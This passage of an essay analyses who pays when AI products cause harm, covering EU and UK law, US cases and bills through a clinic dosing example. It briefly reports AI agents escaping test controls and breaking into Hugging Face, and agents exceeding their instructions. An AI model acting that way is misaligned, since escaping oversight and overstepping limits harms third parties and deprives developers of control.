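In practice, courts often decide whether a design is defective by asking whether a safer one was available at a reasonable cost. If the software firm had no dose check, it would struggle to argue that there wasn't one, since the check costs $30,000 a year and prevents $70,000 of expected harm. For design faults, this strict liability is therefore fairly close to negligence, but the court examines the product rather than the firm's conduct, so the patient doesn't have to show what the firm's staff knew or did.

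A defective product is still defective if it carries a warning that AI can make mistakes. According to the preamble, manufacturers must also expect some misuse, including mistakes by users who aren't concentrating. That includes a busy doctor who approves a note without reading it.

Releasing a better version doesn't by itself show that the old one was defective. This rule is sensible because a provider might otherwise delay a fix for fear that it would count as an admission of a defect.

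The patient can't see inside the software, so Article 9 gives them a way to obtain evidence. Once they have shown that their claim is plausible, the court can order a defendant to disclose the evidence it has, within reasonable limits and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present complicated evidence in an understandable form. A defendant that needs the patient's evidence to answer the claim can ask for it in the same way. But Article 9 doesn't cover companies outside the lawsuit. A patient who sues only the software firm can't use it to get the provider's test results, which is a good reason to sue both.

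Article 10 lets the court presume some of what the patient would otherwise have to prove. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage | A defect |
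| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever the patient can't prove |

The second row could include duties under the AI Act once they apply. The last row matters most for AI. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complex technology, and the patient doesn't have to explain how the system works to show that proof is too difficult. Hacker and Holweg call this a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof. That is an overstatement, because the patient must still show that a defect was likely. If the recording has been kept and the doctor says "5 mg" in it, while the note reads "50 mg", that would probably be enough against the software firm.

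### The model provider's defence

The claim against the provider is harder because the patient has to show that the model itself was defective. Even then, a component maker is not liable under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the defect in the finished product came from the product's design or from the instructions the product's manufacturer gave it. This rule is much harder to apply to a model whose behaviour depends on the software firm's prompt than to a bolt that a factory made exactly as a carmaker ordered.

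Hacker and Holweg suggest testing the unmodified model. If it doesn't produce the harmful output in a statistically significant number of cases, the later changes must have caused it. If it does, the original provider is liable. If the original model and the changes both contributed, the provider and whoever made the changes may both be liable. The following table applies this test to the software firm's prompt, with invented error rates.

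| Wrong doses in 10,000 notes, plain prompt | Wrong doses in 10,000 notes, firm's prompt | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Prompt |
| 60 | 60 | Model |
| 30 | 60 | Both |

The software firm is liable to the patient in all three cases because it made the finished product. The test helps determine whether the provider is liable too.

Statistical significance is a poor standard, however, because it depends on how many notes someone tests. A test of 100 notes has a 55% chance of finding no errors in a model that gets 60 doses wrong in 10,000. With enough notes, even a tiny error rate becomes significant. A better standard would be whether the model makes more errors than people are entitled to expect. The firms will also argue about what counts as a plain prompt, since a model needs some instruction to write a clinical note.

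The test also requires the version of the model that wrote the note, which a hosting provider may have retired. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary store of original models, combined with a presumption against providers that don't deposit theirs. They acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation. A duty to keep old versions for a few years would solve much of the problem, and storing a model costs little compared with training one.

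The provider might also argue that the missing dose check was a fault in the product's design. If courts accepted this argument, the provider would escape liability whenever its customer was careless. But the provider's fix is most valuable in those cases, because when the product has no dose check, the $20,000 fix prevents $50,000 of expected harm a year. Courts should therefore accept the defence only if the product would have been just as defective with a sound model.

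Two other defences are unlikely to help. A manufacturer can normally escape liability for a defect that appeared after it released the product, but not if the defect comes from software it still controls, as a provider that hosts its model does. It can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but people have known for years that language models get numbers wrong.

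### Firms that modify a product

Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into use, counts as a manufacturer. This rule matters more to a hospital group that retrains the finished product to suggest doses for children than to the software firm, which already counts as the manufacturer of its own product. The group would not be liable if it proved that the harm came from a part it hadn't changed.

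The directive takes its test for a substantial modification from product safety law. If that law has no test, a change is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new danger or changes an existing one.

Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should automatically become a manufacturer under the directive. In their view, changing a prompt is rarely a substantial modification, but fine-tuning on risky data is one even if it uses little computing. Using the same test for both laws would be simpler for firms. But the European Commission's one-third compute threshold for modified models doesn't bind courts deciding liability, which is good because fine-tuning below that threshold can also be dangerous.

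If a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's own service, the provider may still be liable for defects that appear afterwards. The directive treats a modification as within a manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it, and a provider that sells a fine-tuning service arguably authorises the changes customers make with it. This liability would give the provider a good reason to screen training data and retest the model, both of which it can do more cheaply than a small customer.

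### How the two firms share the bill

If both firms are liable, Article 12 lets the patient collect the full $5 million from either. Under Article 13, neither can reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor was careless too. The firm that pays can seek recourse from the other under Article 14, but the directive leaves the split to national law. German law has traditionally looked mainly at how far each party caused the loss, though fault can also matter.

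Under this arrangement, if national courts made a careless firm reimburse a careful one in full and split the loss between two careful firms, both firms would have as much reason to take care as under the negligence rule in the earlier comparison, and every injured patient would receive compensation.

The firms' contract can easily undermine this. Article 15 forbids contract terms that limit liability to the injured person, but it doesn't mention terms between firms. National laws can't cap the patient's compensation either. The ban on such contract terms protects patients who never agreed to them and those who signed a clinic's consent form without thinking about defective software. It also stops the firms from saving money by leaving patients with the loss.

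Suppose the contract caps what each firm can recover from the other at $300,000, with no indemnity for injuries. The provider then bears $4.7 million if the patient collects from it and $300,000 if the patient collects from the software firm. With the dose check in place, the fix is worth making for the provider only if it expects to bear at least $4 million on average, which would require patients to collect from it in about 84% of cases. But the software firm would then bear only about $1 million on average and would save money by dropping its check. A rule that makes the careless firm pay would therefore work better than leaving the division of liability to the victim's choice of defendant.

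Article 12(2) expressly allows a manufacturer that builds another company's software into its product to waive its right of recourse against that company if the company is small. Under EU rules, a small company has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. According to the preamble, the waiver is meant to support innovation by small software makers, and the manufacturer of the finished product is liable to the victim anyway.

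For example, a five-person company might supply a large maker of hospital software with a tool that recognises drug names. The large company can test the tool and is better able to pay, so the waiver often makes sense. But the waiver is harmful if only the supplier can find the fault, because it gives the supplier less reason to look. It also protects the supplier only partly, since an injured patient can still sue the supplier for the full amount.

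In the clinic case, the small company would need recourse against the model provider, which is far too large to use Article 12(2). Whether the provider can still rely on its ordinary liability cap is debatable. A customer could argue that the directive would not need a special exception for small suppliers if every supplier could limit recourse. The provider could answer that the directive leaves recourse to national law, which usually lets businesses agree on such limits. The provider's reading fits the text slightly better, though the customer's would do more for safety.

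### Harms and software outside the directive

Article 6 covers only injuries to people and some damage to their property and data.

| Harm | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury or a medically recognised psychological one | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop used both at home and for work | Yes |
| Loss of work files on that laptop | No |
| Loss of family photos | Yes, unless the owner can recover them at no cost |
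| Damage to a clinic's servers | No, because it is business property |
| Money lost because software wrongly rejected a loan application | No |
| Discrimination by a hiring tool | No |
| A leak of medical records | No, though data protection law may give a claim |

These limits reduce the number of lawsuits, and a large business can protect itself by contract, but the software firm has much less power to do so. Job applicants usually have no contract with the company that makes a hiring tool, so if the tool discriminates against them, they have to rely on other laws, which can be strong. Hacker and Holweg note that liability under EU discrimination law doesn't depend on fault. For defamation, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in 2013 that Google could be liable for harmful search suggestions once it knew about them.

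The directive also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a group of volunteers publishes a model and the software firm builds it into a paid product, the firm, not the volunteers, is liable for defects in the model. The firm chose the model and can test it, and volunteers would probably stop publishing if they faced multimillion-dollar claims.

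It is less clear whether the open-source exemption covers a model that a large company gives away to attract customers to its paid services. A product can be commercial even if it is free, and Januschewsky suspects that the model's connection to the company's business matters more than its price. Many companies also publish models under licences that forbid certain uses. These models may not qualify for the exemption at all, because the preamble describes open-source software as free for anyone to use, modify and redistribute.

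### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims and would have helped with some of the harms the revised directive leaves out. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the proposal would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims, let courts request evidence from AI providers, and created a presumption of causation under certain conditions.

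Suppose a bank's software wrongly rejects a loan application because its maker tested it carelessly. Under the proposal, the applicant would still have had to prove the maker's carelessness and that the rejection caused a loss. But the court could have presumed that the carelessness led to the rejection, which is the hardest step for an outsider to prove. The proposal would have helped the injured patient less, because the patient can already use similar rules against the software firm and the provider. It could still have helped with a negligence claim against the clinic.

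The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" among the member states. The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) points out that the proposal's prospects were already poor. The European Parliament's internal market committee also rejected it in May, by 32 votes to 15, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*.

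The proposed AI liability directive would have left each country to decide what counts as fault. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on it, was thus too optimistic when he argued that one set of rules could replace 27 national ones (Stieffatre, *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*). The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025, and in December Parliament's legal affairs committee decided against suing over the withdrawal. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on national law (Baker McKenzie, 2026).

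### The debate over reviving it

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 renewed interest in the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says that several MEPs saw gaps in the law's protection for people and businesses harmed by AI companies' experiments. The European Parliament debated the issue on 22 October.

Socialists and Greens wanted new liability rules. The Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, pointed out that the maker of an exploding phone charger has to pay for the damage and asked why AI companies should be different. She wants a law that also covers the development and testing of AI, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

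The Swedish centre-right MEP Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that she accused the other side of living on a "different planet" while European developers fell behind American and Chinese ones. But the AI Act doesn't answer the main argument for liability rules. The Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares's outlet that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims.

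For injuries, Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because from 9 December the revised directive treats a software maker much like the maker of a charger. The comparison is stronger for break-ins such as the one at Hugging Face, because the directive doesn't let a company claim for its own losses and doesn't cover business data. A developer also isn't liable for a product that it has neither sold nor put into service.

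Reviving the 2022 proposal would help victims prove a developer's fault, but it would not make the developer strictly liable, so it would not fill that gap by itself. A new law on testing, as van Sparrentak proposes, could impose strict liability, which suits tests that a single company controls. The law would also avoid much of the cost that worries Kokalari, since few small European firms run such tests.

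Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the withdrawn directive but met "a big reluctance" from national governments. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover parts of the problem. The same governments would have to approve any new proposal, and they might accept a narrow law on dangerous tests more readily than new rules of evidence for every kind of AI.

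## How courts have divided fault

Courts must use much older law to decide who pays for an AI product's mistake where the EU's product rules don't apply, and for many of the losses those rules exclude. They have had few chances to do so. In five of the best-known cases, no court has yet divided a loss between a model provider and a separate business that used its model. Only one of the five is known to have ended in a final judgment.

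| Case | Defendant | Stage reached | Did one company make and run the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Airline | Final decision, February 2024 | Not stated |
| Mobley v. Workday | Vendor of hiring software | Judge let the claim proceed, July 2024 | No, employers used Workday's software |
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | App maker and Google | Judge let most claims proceed, May 2025; settlement, January 2026 | Disputed, because of Google's alleged part in the model |
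| German case on AI summaries | Google | Ruling against Google, June 2026 | Yes |
| California v. OpenAI | OpenAI | Filed November 2026, no ruling | Yes |

### Businesses and their chatbots

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, arose from a flight that Jake Moffatt booked in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. A chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare afterwards, but the airline's staff later said they could not. Moffatt claimed the difference in price, about C$880.

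Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's tribunal, called this "a remarkable submission", according to Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. He held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, reports that Rivers awarded C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who relies on it. Rivers found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate.

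Air Canada was probably the cheapest cost avoider too, because it knew its own fare rules and could have tested the chatbot on them in minutes. But the case is a weak guide to foundation models. Decisions about small claims don't bind other courts, and Moffatt didn't sue whoever supplied the chatbot. The chatbot was also already in use the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was probably a much simpler program.

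The German ruling concerns the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google argued that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. This appears to go further than the 2013 German ruling on search suggestions, which made Google liable only once it knew about the harm. Schneier, writing in the same month as the new ruling, was not sure it would hold.

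Schneier estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. This estimate is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary, but the true number must still be very large. Only Google can reduce the error rate, and a user who checks every summary against its sources gains little from having one, so it makes sense for Google to pay. The ruling is much less helpful for judging the liability of a business that builds a product on Google's model, because in this case Google both made the model and published the answers.

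Schneier proposes that the law treat every AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. A company that publishes a summary would be liable for its errors, whether a person or a program wrote it. That is a good rule for protecting the public, but it doesn't establish how the company and its suppliers should divide liability, because it treats the program like a human writer, who has no manufacturer. In the clinic case, the patient would have a claim against the clinic, but the rule wouldn't establish whether the software firm or the model provider should repay the clinic.

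### Vendors as their customers' agents

In Mobley v. Workday, Derek Mobley sued the provider of hiring software rather than the employers that used it. He says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that screened applicants with Workday's software, and that all of them turned him down. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability.

US job discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let Mobley, a rejected job applicant, argue that Workday was such an agent, because employers had allegedly handed its software the job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. One of his rejections came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In May 2025 she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided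 whether the software discriminates.

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites the case alongside Moffatt as authority on deployers' responsibility, but the case matters mainly for vendors. A vendor can compare results across all its customers, while a small employer may see too few applicants to notice a pattern. Holding only the employer liable would therefore leave out the party with the best evidence. The employer still matters because it decides how much to rely on the software.

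The reasoning wouldn't easily apply to the company that trained a model inside Workday's software, because employers delegated nothing to that company. The reasoning also depends on the wording of discrimination laws. In an ordinary injury claim, agency law mainly makes the principal pay for what its agent does, so it would help the patient more in a claim against the clinic than in one against the clinic's suppliers.

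### An app maker and its alleged component supplier

Garcia v. Character Technologies came closest to testing the liability of a company further up the supply chain. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbot characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, for negligence and for supplying a defective product, among other claims. She also sued Google, alleging that the app's model grew out of chatbot technology its two founders had developed while working there.

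In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She also declined at that stage to hold that the US constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) predicts long disputes over liability on such points, because legal scholars disagree about how far free-speech protections cover models and their output.

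Conway let a claim against Google proceed under the rule for component suppliers. In the version many American courts follow, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective and causes the harm. If the component is sound, the supplier is liable only if it played a substantial role in building the component into the product, and the integration made the product defective. Garcia had alleged that Google played such a role. The defendants settled the case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the allegation was true.

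In the clinic example, this rule means that a provider with a sound model wouldn't be liable for the software firm's missing dose check, which is sensible because the provider can't install the check. If the model itself copies numbers badly, the provider could be liable however little it knew about the firm's product. But the patient would have to prove that fault and persuade the court that software is a product. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), no state court has clearly settled that question.

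The rule could discourage providers from helping their customers. A provider that sends engineers to help the software firm design the note-taking product risks liability for the whole design, even though the firm needs the provider's knowledge of how the model fails. Under the American Law Institute's standard summary of the law, technical advice alone doesn't count as taking a substantial part in the design, which reduces this risk.

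Courts protect component suppliers partly because their risks are hard to insure. In O'Neil v. Crane (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold Crane and Warren Pumps, which had supplied valves and pumps for warships, liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had made. The court doubted that a manufacturer could insure against the unknown risks of every product that might be used with its own. Ramakrishnan argues that this concern is even greater for foundation models, which have far more uses than a valve. The concern is weaker when a provider hosts its model and sells access to a firm that it knows will use the model in medical software, because the provider can charge for that risk.

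### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

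In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta describes the attack as foreseeable and alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack days later, when Hugging Face told it. No court has ruled on these allegations.

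The claims rest on California's law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. The state is asking for court orders, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted a separate violation for each person a misleading statement reached. For OpenAI, an order to change how it runs its tests would probably matter more than $400,000 in penalties.

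If the state wins, the result will show what care a company must take in its own tests, but not how to divide a loss when a customer runs the agent.

### Duty of care and later misuse

In American negligence cases, a duty of care is usually easy to establish when carelessness creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, as it does for the patient. It is much harder to establish when the claimant has lost only money. In Ultramares v. Touche (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report, and a company that relied on it lost money on a loan. New York's highest court held that the lender couldn't recover its loss for mere negligence, because it had no contract or similar relationship with the accountants.

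An American passenger who lost money because of an airline's chatbot would face the same obstacle in a negligence claim against the company that trained the model. Ramakrishnan describes several other gaps. If a careless developer's sales agent defrauds a customer, or its security agent wrongly locks a shopper in a store, the victim would normally have no negligence claim against the developer under existing law, because the harm is neither physical injury nor property damage. The same is true if an agent repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it but forces the company to spend heavily on investigating the intrusion.

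He proposes filling these gaps with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate civil wrongs if a person did them. He finds some support in a 2023 New York ruling that let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for supervising him carelessly. A developer is even more closely connected to its agent than a bank is to its employee, because the developer made the agent. Testing firms, data suppliers and cloud companies might owe a narrower duty, perhaps only to avoid gross negligence. This would be a large change, but it would put some of the loss on the companies that can make an agent less likely to cause such harm.

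A defendant can also argue that someone else's later act caused the harm. American courts are more likely to accept this argument if the later act was unforeseeable or was a deliberate crime that the defendant had no particular reason to expect. It is predictable that a busy doctor will approve an automatically written note without reading it, so the software firm and the model provider probably couldn't escape liability by blaming the doctor.

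Liability for criminal misuse is less clear. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack into someone's crypto wallet. Holding the developer liable for that would discourage useful teaching. Courts can already limit such claims, and have held, for example, that car dealers don't have to check whether their customers have driving licences. The AI researcher Andrew Ng goes further and argues that only specific applications should create liability, never the underlying model. Ramakrishnan rejects this. In the clinic case, Ng's rule would give the provider no legal reason to make a $20,000 fix that nobody else can make.

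*Law at the Speed of AI* says that courts look at whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened. This is its response to a developer who might argue that it couldn't foresee what its agent would do. So many agents have exceeded their instructions that their unpredictability is now a known risk.

### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Many legal scholars want strict liability for AI companies, partly because victims would not have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because foundation models bring benefits that developers can't charge for. For example, a developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about safe doses would make its model refuse too many reasonable questions about medicines.

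In the earlier example, the note-taking product lost $10,000 a year under strict liability, after the software firm paid for its check and the remaining injuries. Suppose better notes also save other hospitals $25,000 a year, and the firm can't charge them for it. The product is then worth $15,000 a year to society, but the firm may still withdraw it. Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy for the benefits to others. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't stop a developer from blocking particular answers that might lead to lawsuits, and that a government couldn't realistically subsidize each useful answer separately.

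Negligence also has a serious weakness, because the patient has to show what the provider did wrong, and AI companies hold the best evidence and employ most of the experts. Ramakrishnan adds that many outside experts used to work for these companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models.

His solution is a "behavioral malfunction" rule. A claimant who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could take the case to a jury, and the jury could infer carelessness from the behaviour alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Courts could identify malfunctions by asking whether the behaviour would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, whether it violated a clear expectation of safety, or whether it went against the developer's own specific intentions.

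The idea extends the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). If a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, a court can infer that someone in the warehouse was careless. Ramakrishnan's examples are chatbots that encourage suicide or confirm a psychotic user's delusions. He would treat a plausible but mistaken diagnosis differently, because even a careful developer's model will sometimes make one. A note that reads "50 mg" when the doctor said "5 mg" is closer to a clear malfunction.

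Easier proof could affect whether the provider makes its fix. In the earlier comparison, a careless provider faced $30,000 a year in expected damages if the software firm was careful, and the fix cost $20,000. If only half of injured patients can prove their case, the expected damages fall to $15,000, so the provider skips the fix. If the malfunction rule raised that share to 80%, the provider would expect to pay $24,000 and would make the fix.

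But the rule doesn't settle which company was careless. The model, the software firm's prompt or both may have caused the wrong dose. If juries blamed the model every time, the software firm would owe nothing and could save $30,000 a year by dropping its check. It would be better to let the patient bring claims against both firms before a jury and make each explain what it did. California's Supreme Court did something similar in Ybarra v. Spangard (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and couldn't know which of the staff had caused it.

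### Objections to his proposal

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, prefers product liability because it focuses on defects in the product rather than on developers' practices, which are often hidden from outsiders. This would help the patient, who could point to the missing check without knowing what the firm's staff had discussed. Ramakrishnan answers that product liability covers only what companies sell or distribute, so it would exclude stolen models and internal tests such as the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Courts can use both approaches, applying product liability to commercial products and negligence to the rest. Ramakrishnan considers the case for adding product liability stronger than the case for general strict liability.

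Others think even this much liability would be harmful. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* warns that lawsuits could halt innovation in American software, and notes that COVID vaccine makers and rocket launch companies received legal protection. But a negligence rule requires a company to take only those precautions that are worth their cost. Congress also set up programmes to compensate people seriously injured by vaccines, and AI users have nothing similar.

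Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira argue that having to prove negligence leads victims' lawyers to uncover what companies knew, which can damage reputations and prompt regulators to act. Making claims easier to prove might leave more of this hidden. Ramakrishnan thinks it unfair to make a victim with a good claim spend more money for the public's benefit. He also expects lawyers to keep investigating. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT, have accused OpenAI of rushing the product out despite objections from its safety researchers.

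Ramakrishnan himself raises the most important objection, that liability can discourage companies from looking for danger. A provider that tests its model on medical notes and finds garbled doses has created evidence against itself. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a failure to test as careless, but they would act only after someone was hurt and had sued. He concludes that regulators or independent experts must make sure developers investigate risks in advance.

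### The UK legal statement

Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, presented the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's July 2026 statement as an attempt to provide certainty while court decisions are still few, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*. The statement doesn't bind judges, but Whittaker notes that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

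Lavy and colleagues conclude that existing English law can deal with harm from AI without a special regime. An AI system can't be liable because it isn't a legal person, so a court has to find a responsible person or company. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that the starting point is contract, and that negligence is the main fallback for victims who have no contract or whose contract doesn't cover the loss.

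Clyde & Co give the example of a retailer whose AI system underestimates Christmas demand for a popular product, so the retailer loses millions in sales. The damages it can recover depend first on its contract, which may cap them or exclude lost profits.

The statement also covers organisations that adopt or pass on AI output as their own. They may be liable for its content, so an English court might well have decided Moffatt's case the same way.

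According to Legal IT Insider, the taskforce's position is that neither the developer nor a professional user is liable when independent bad actors misuse AI, because the misuse breaks the chain of causation. If courts applied this without exception, developers would have little legal reason to make their models resist misuse, though they are usually best placed to do so. English law allows exceptions. In Home Office v Dorset Yacht (1970), young offenders damaged a yacht while escaping from an island. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable if its officers had failed to supervise the offenders properly. A developer that ignores obvious, repeated abuse on its own servers might be liable on similar grounds.

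A court hearing the injured patient's claim would look at whether the defendants tested the product properly, built in safeguards and monitored the risks. But the taskforce thinks a foundation model developer will rarely owe a duty of care for untested uses, so the patient would probably have a claim only against the clinic and the software firm.

This also limits what those two can recover from the provider. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a company that has paid a victim can claim a share only from others who are liable to that victim for the same damage. If the provider owed the patient no duty, the software firm could not claim a share from it, even if the model caused the wrong dose. The firm could claim only under its contract with the provider, which caps liability at $300,000.

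## American statutes and bills on AI liability

American courts also have to rely mostly on older law, because Congress has passed no general statute on who pays when AI causes harm. Its members have proposed several bills. Some would make it easier to sue AI companies, and one would protect them if they disclose enough about their products. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse. A few states have passed narrower laws.

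Most of these measures divide responsibility between "developers" and "deployers". As in Europe, a deployer can be a business that uses an AI product, such as the clinic. Some American bills also include businesses that supply somebody else's AI to others, such as the software firm.

| Measure | Who can be liable | Standard | Main defence or shield | Can a contract shift the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
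| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Developers, and deployers in limited cases | Negligence and strict liability | No reasonable safer design existed, for most design claims | Not through an "unreasonable" limit |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (federal bill) | Developers and operators of AI agents | Developer should have known; operator knew | Reasonable safeguards, for developers | Not for a criminal conviction |
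| RISE Act (federal bill) | Mainly the professional who used the AI | Existing law | Disclosure by the developer | An immune developer has little to shift |
| California's law on autonomous AI (in force) | Anyone liable under existing law | Existing law | Any except that the AI acted autonomously | Yes |
| Colorado's 2026 law (starts January 2027) | Developers and deployers | Specific duties, plus discrimination law | The other party's share of the fault | Not for a firm's own discrimination |

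### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would treat AI systems as products. Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. In late August 2026, PolicyRisk, a service that tracks legislation, still listed its status as introduced.

A developer could be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken express promise, and strictly liable for a defect that made its product unreasonably dangerous. To prove careless design, the patient would normally have to show that a reasonable, safer design was available, such as one with the software firm's dose check. The court could also infer a defect from the accident if defects ordinarily cause accidents of that kind.

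Developers wouldn't have to warn adults about obvious risks. A provider could argue that everyone knows language models make mistakes, but that argument would defeat only the claim about warnings. The patient could still argue that the model copied numbers badly.

The bill covers financial and reputational harm, so it would help people the EU's product rules leave out, such as an applicant rejected by a faulty loan tool. But only individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue under it, so a company such as Hugging Face would have to rely on other law after a break-in.

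Deployers are liable in fewer situations. A deployer takes on a developer's liability if it intentionally misuses the product or makes a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change to the product's purpose, function or design that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably expected. Otherwise, the court must dismiss the deployer from the case if the developer is part of the lawsuit and can pay. If the developer can't pay or the court has no jurisdiction over it, the deployer takes on its liability.

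These rules suit the clinic reasonably well. A doctor who approves a note without reading it hasn't modified the product or intentionally misused it, so the clinic would have no liability under the bill. The patient could probably still sue the clinic for its own carelessness under state law, which the bill overrides only where the two conflict.

The software firm's position is much less clear because the bill has no separate rule for components. The firm designed the note-taking product, which makes it a developer. It also supplies the provider's model to others, which makes it a deployer of that model. If a court treated it only as a deployer, building a product on the model would be an intended use, and the court would have to dismiss the firm from the case. The provider would then make its $20,000 fix, but the firm would have no reason to run its $30,000 check unless the provider required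 it. The total cost would be $70,000 a year instead of $55,000. Treating each firm as the developer of its own product would avoid this problem.

A provider couldn't escape liability just by banning medical use. The ban might make the software firm liable for misuse, but the provider would remain liable for a defect that made the model dangerous under foreseeable misuse. If both contributed to the harm, each would be jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". That wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally means each party owes the whole amount. If courts limited each company to its portion, a careless company would have less reason to take care, as Kornhauser and Revesz found with the landfill.

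The bill's most unusual rule would bar a developer from "unreasonably" limiting its liability in a contract with a deployer, whereas the EU directive protects only the injured person from such limits. A $300,000 cap on a $5 million loss looks unreasonable, especially in terms that the software firm couldn't negotiate, but the bill doesn't define the word. A deployer that has to pay in the developer's place could seek repayment from the developer, but the rule on contracts doesn't mention indemnities that run the other way. A provider might therefore keep a clause that makes its customer repay whatever the provider owes the patient. That would weaken the provider's incentive to prevent harm just as much as a cap does, so the ban should cover both.

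The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it passed, as long as the victim sued afterwards. This might compensate some people who would otherwise get nothing, but it can't change how careful companies were before the bill passed.

Linda Lipsen, who heads the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, supports the bill because it would let victims go before a judge and jury, as they can with other products (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*). Her members would gain work from the bill, but her comparison with other products is fair.

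### Hacking by AI agents

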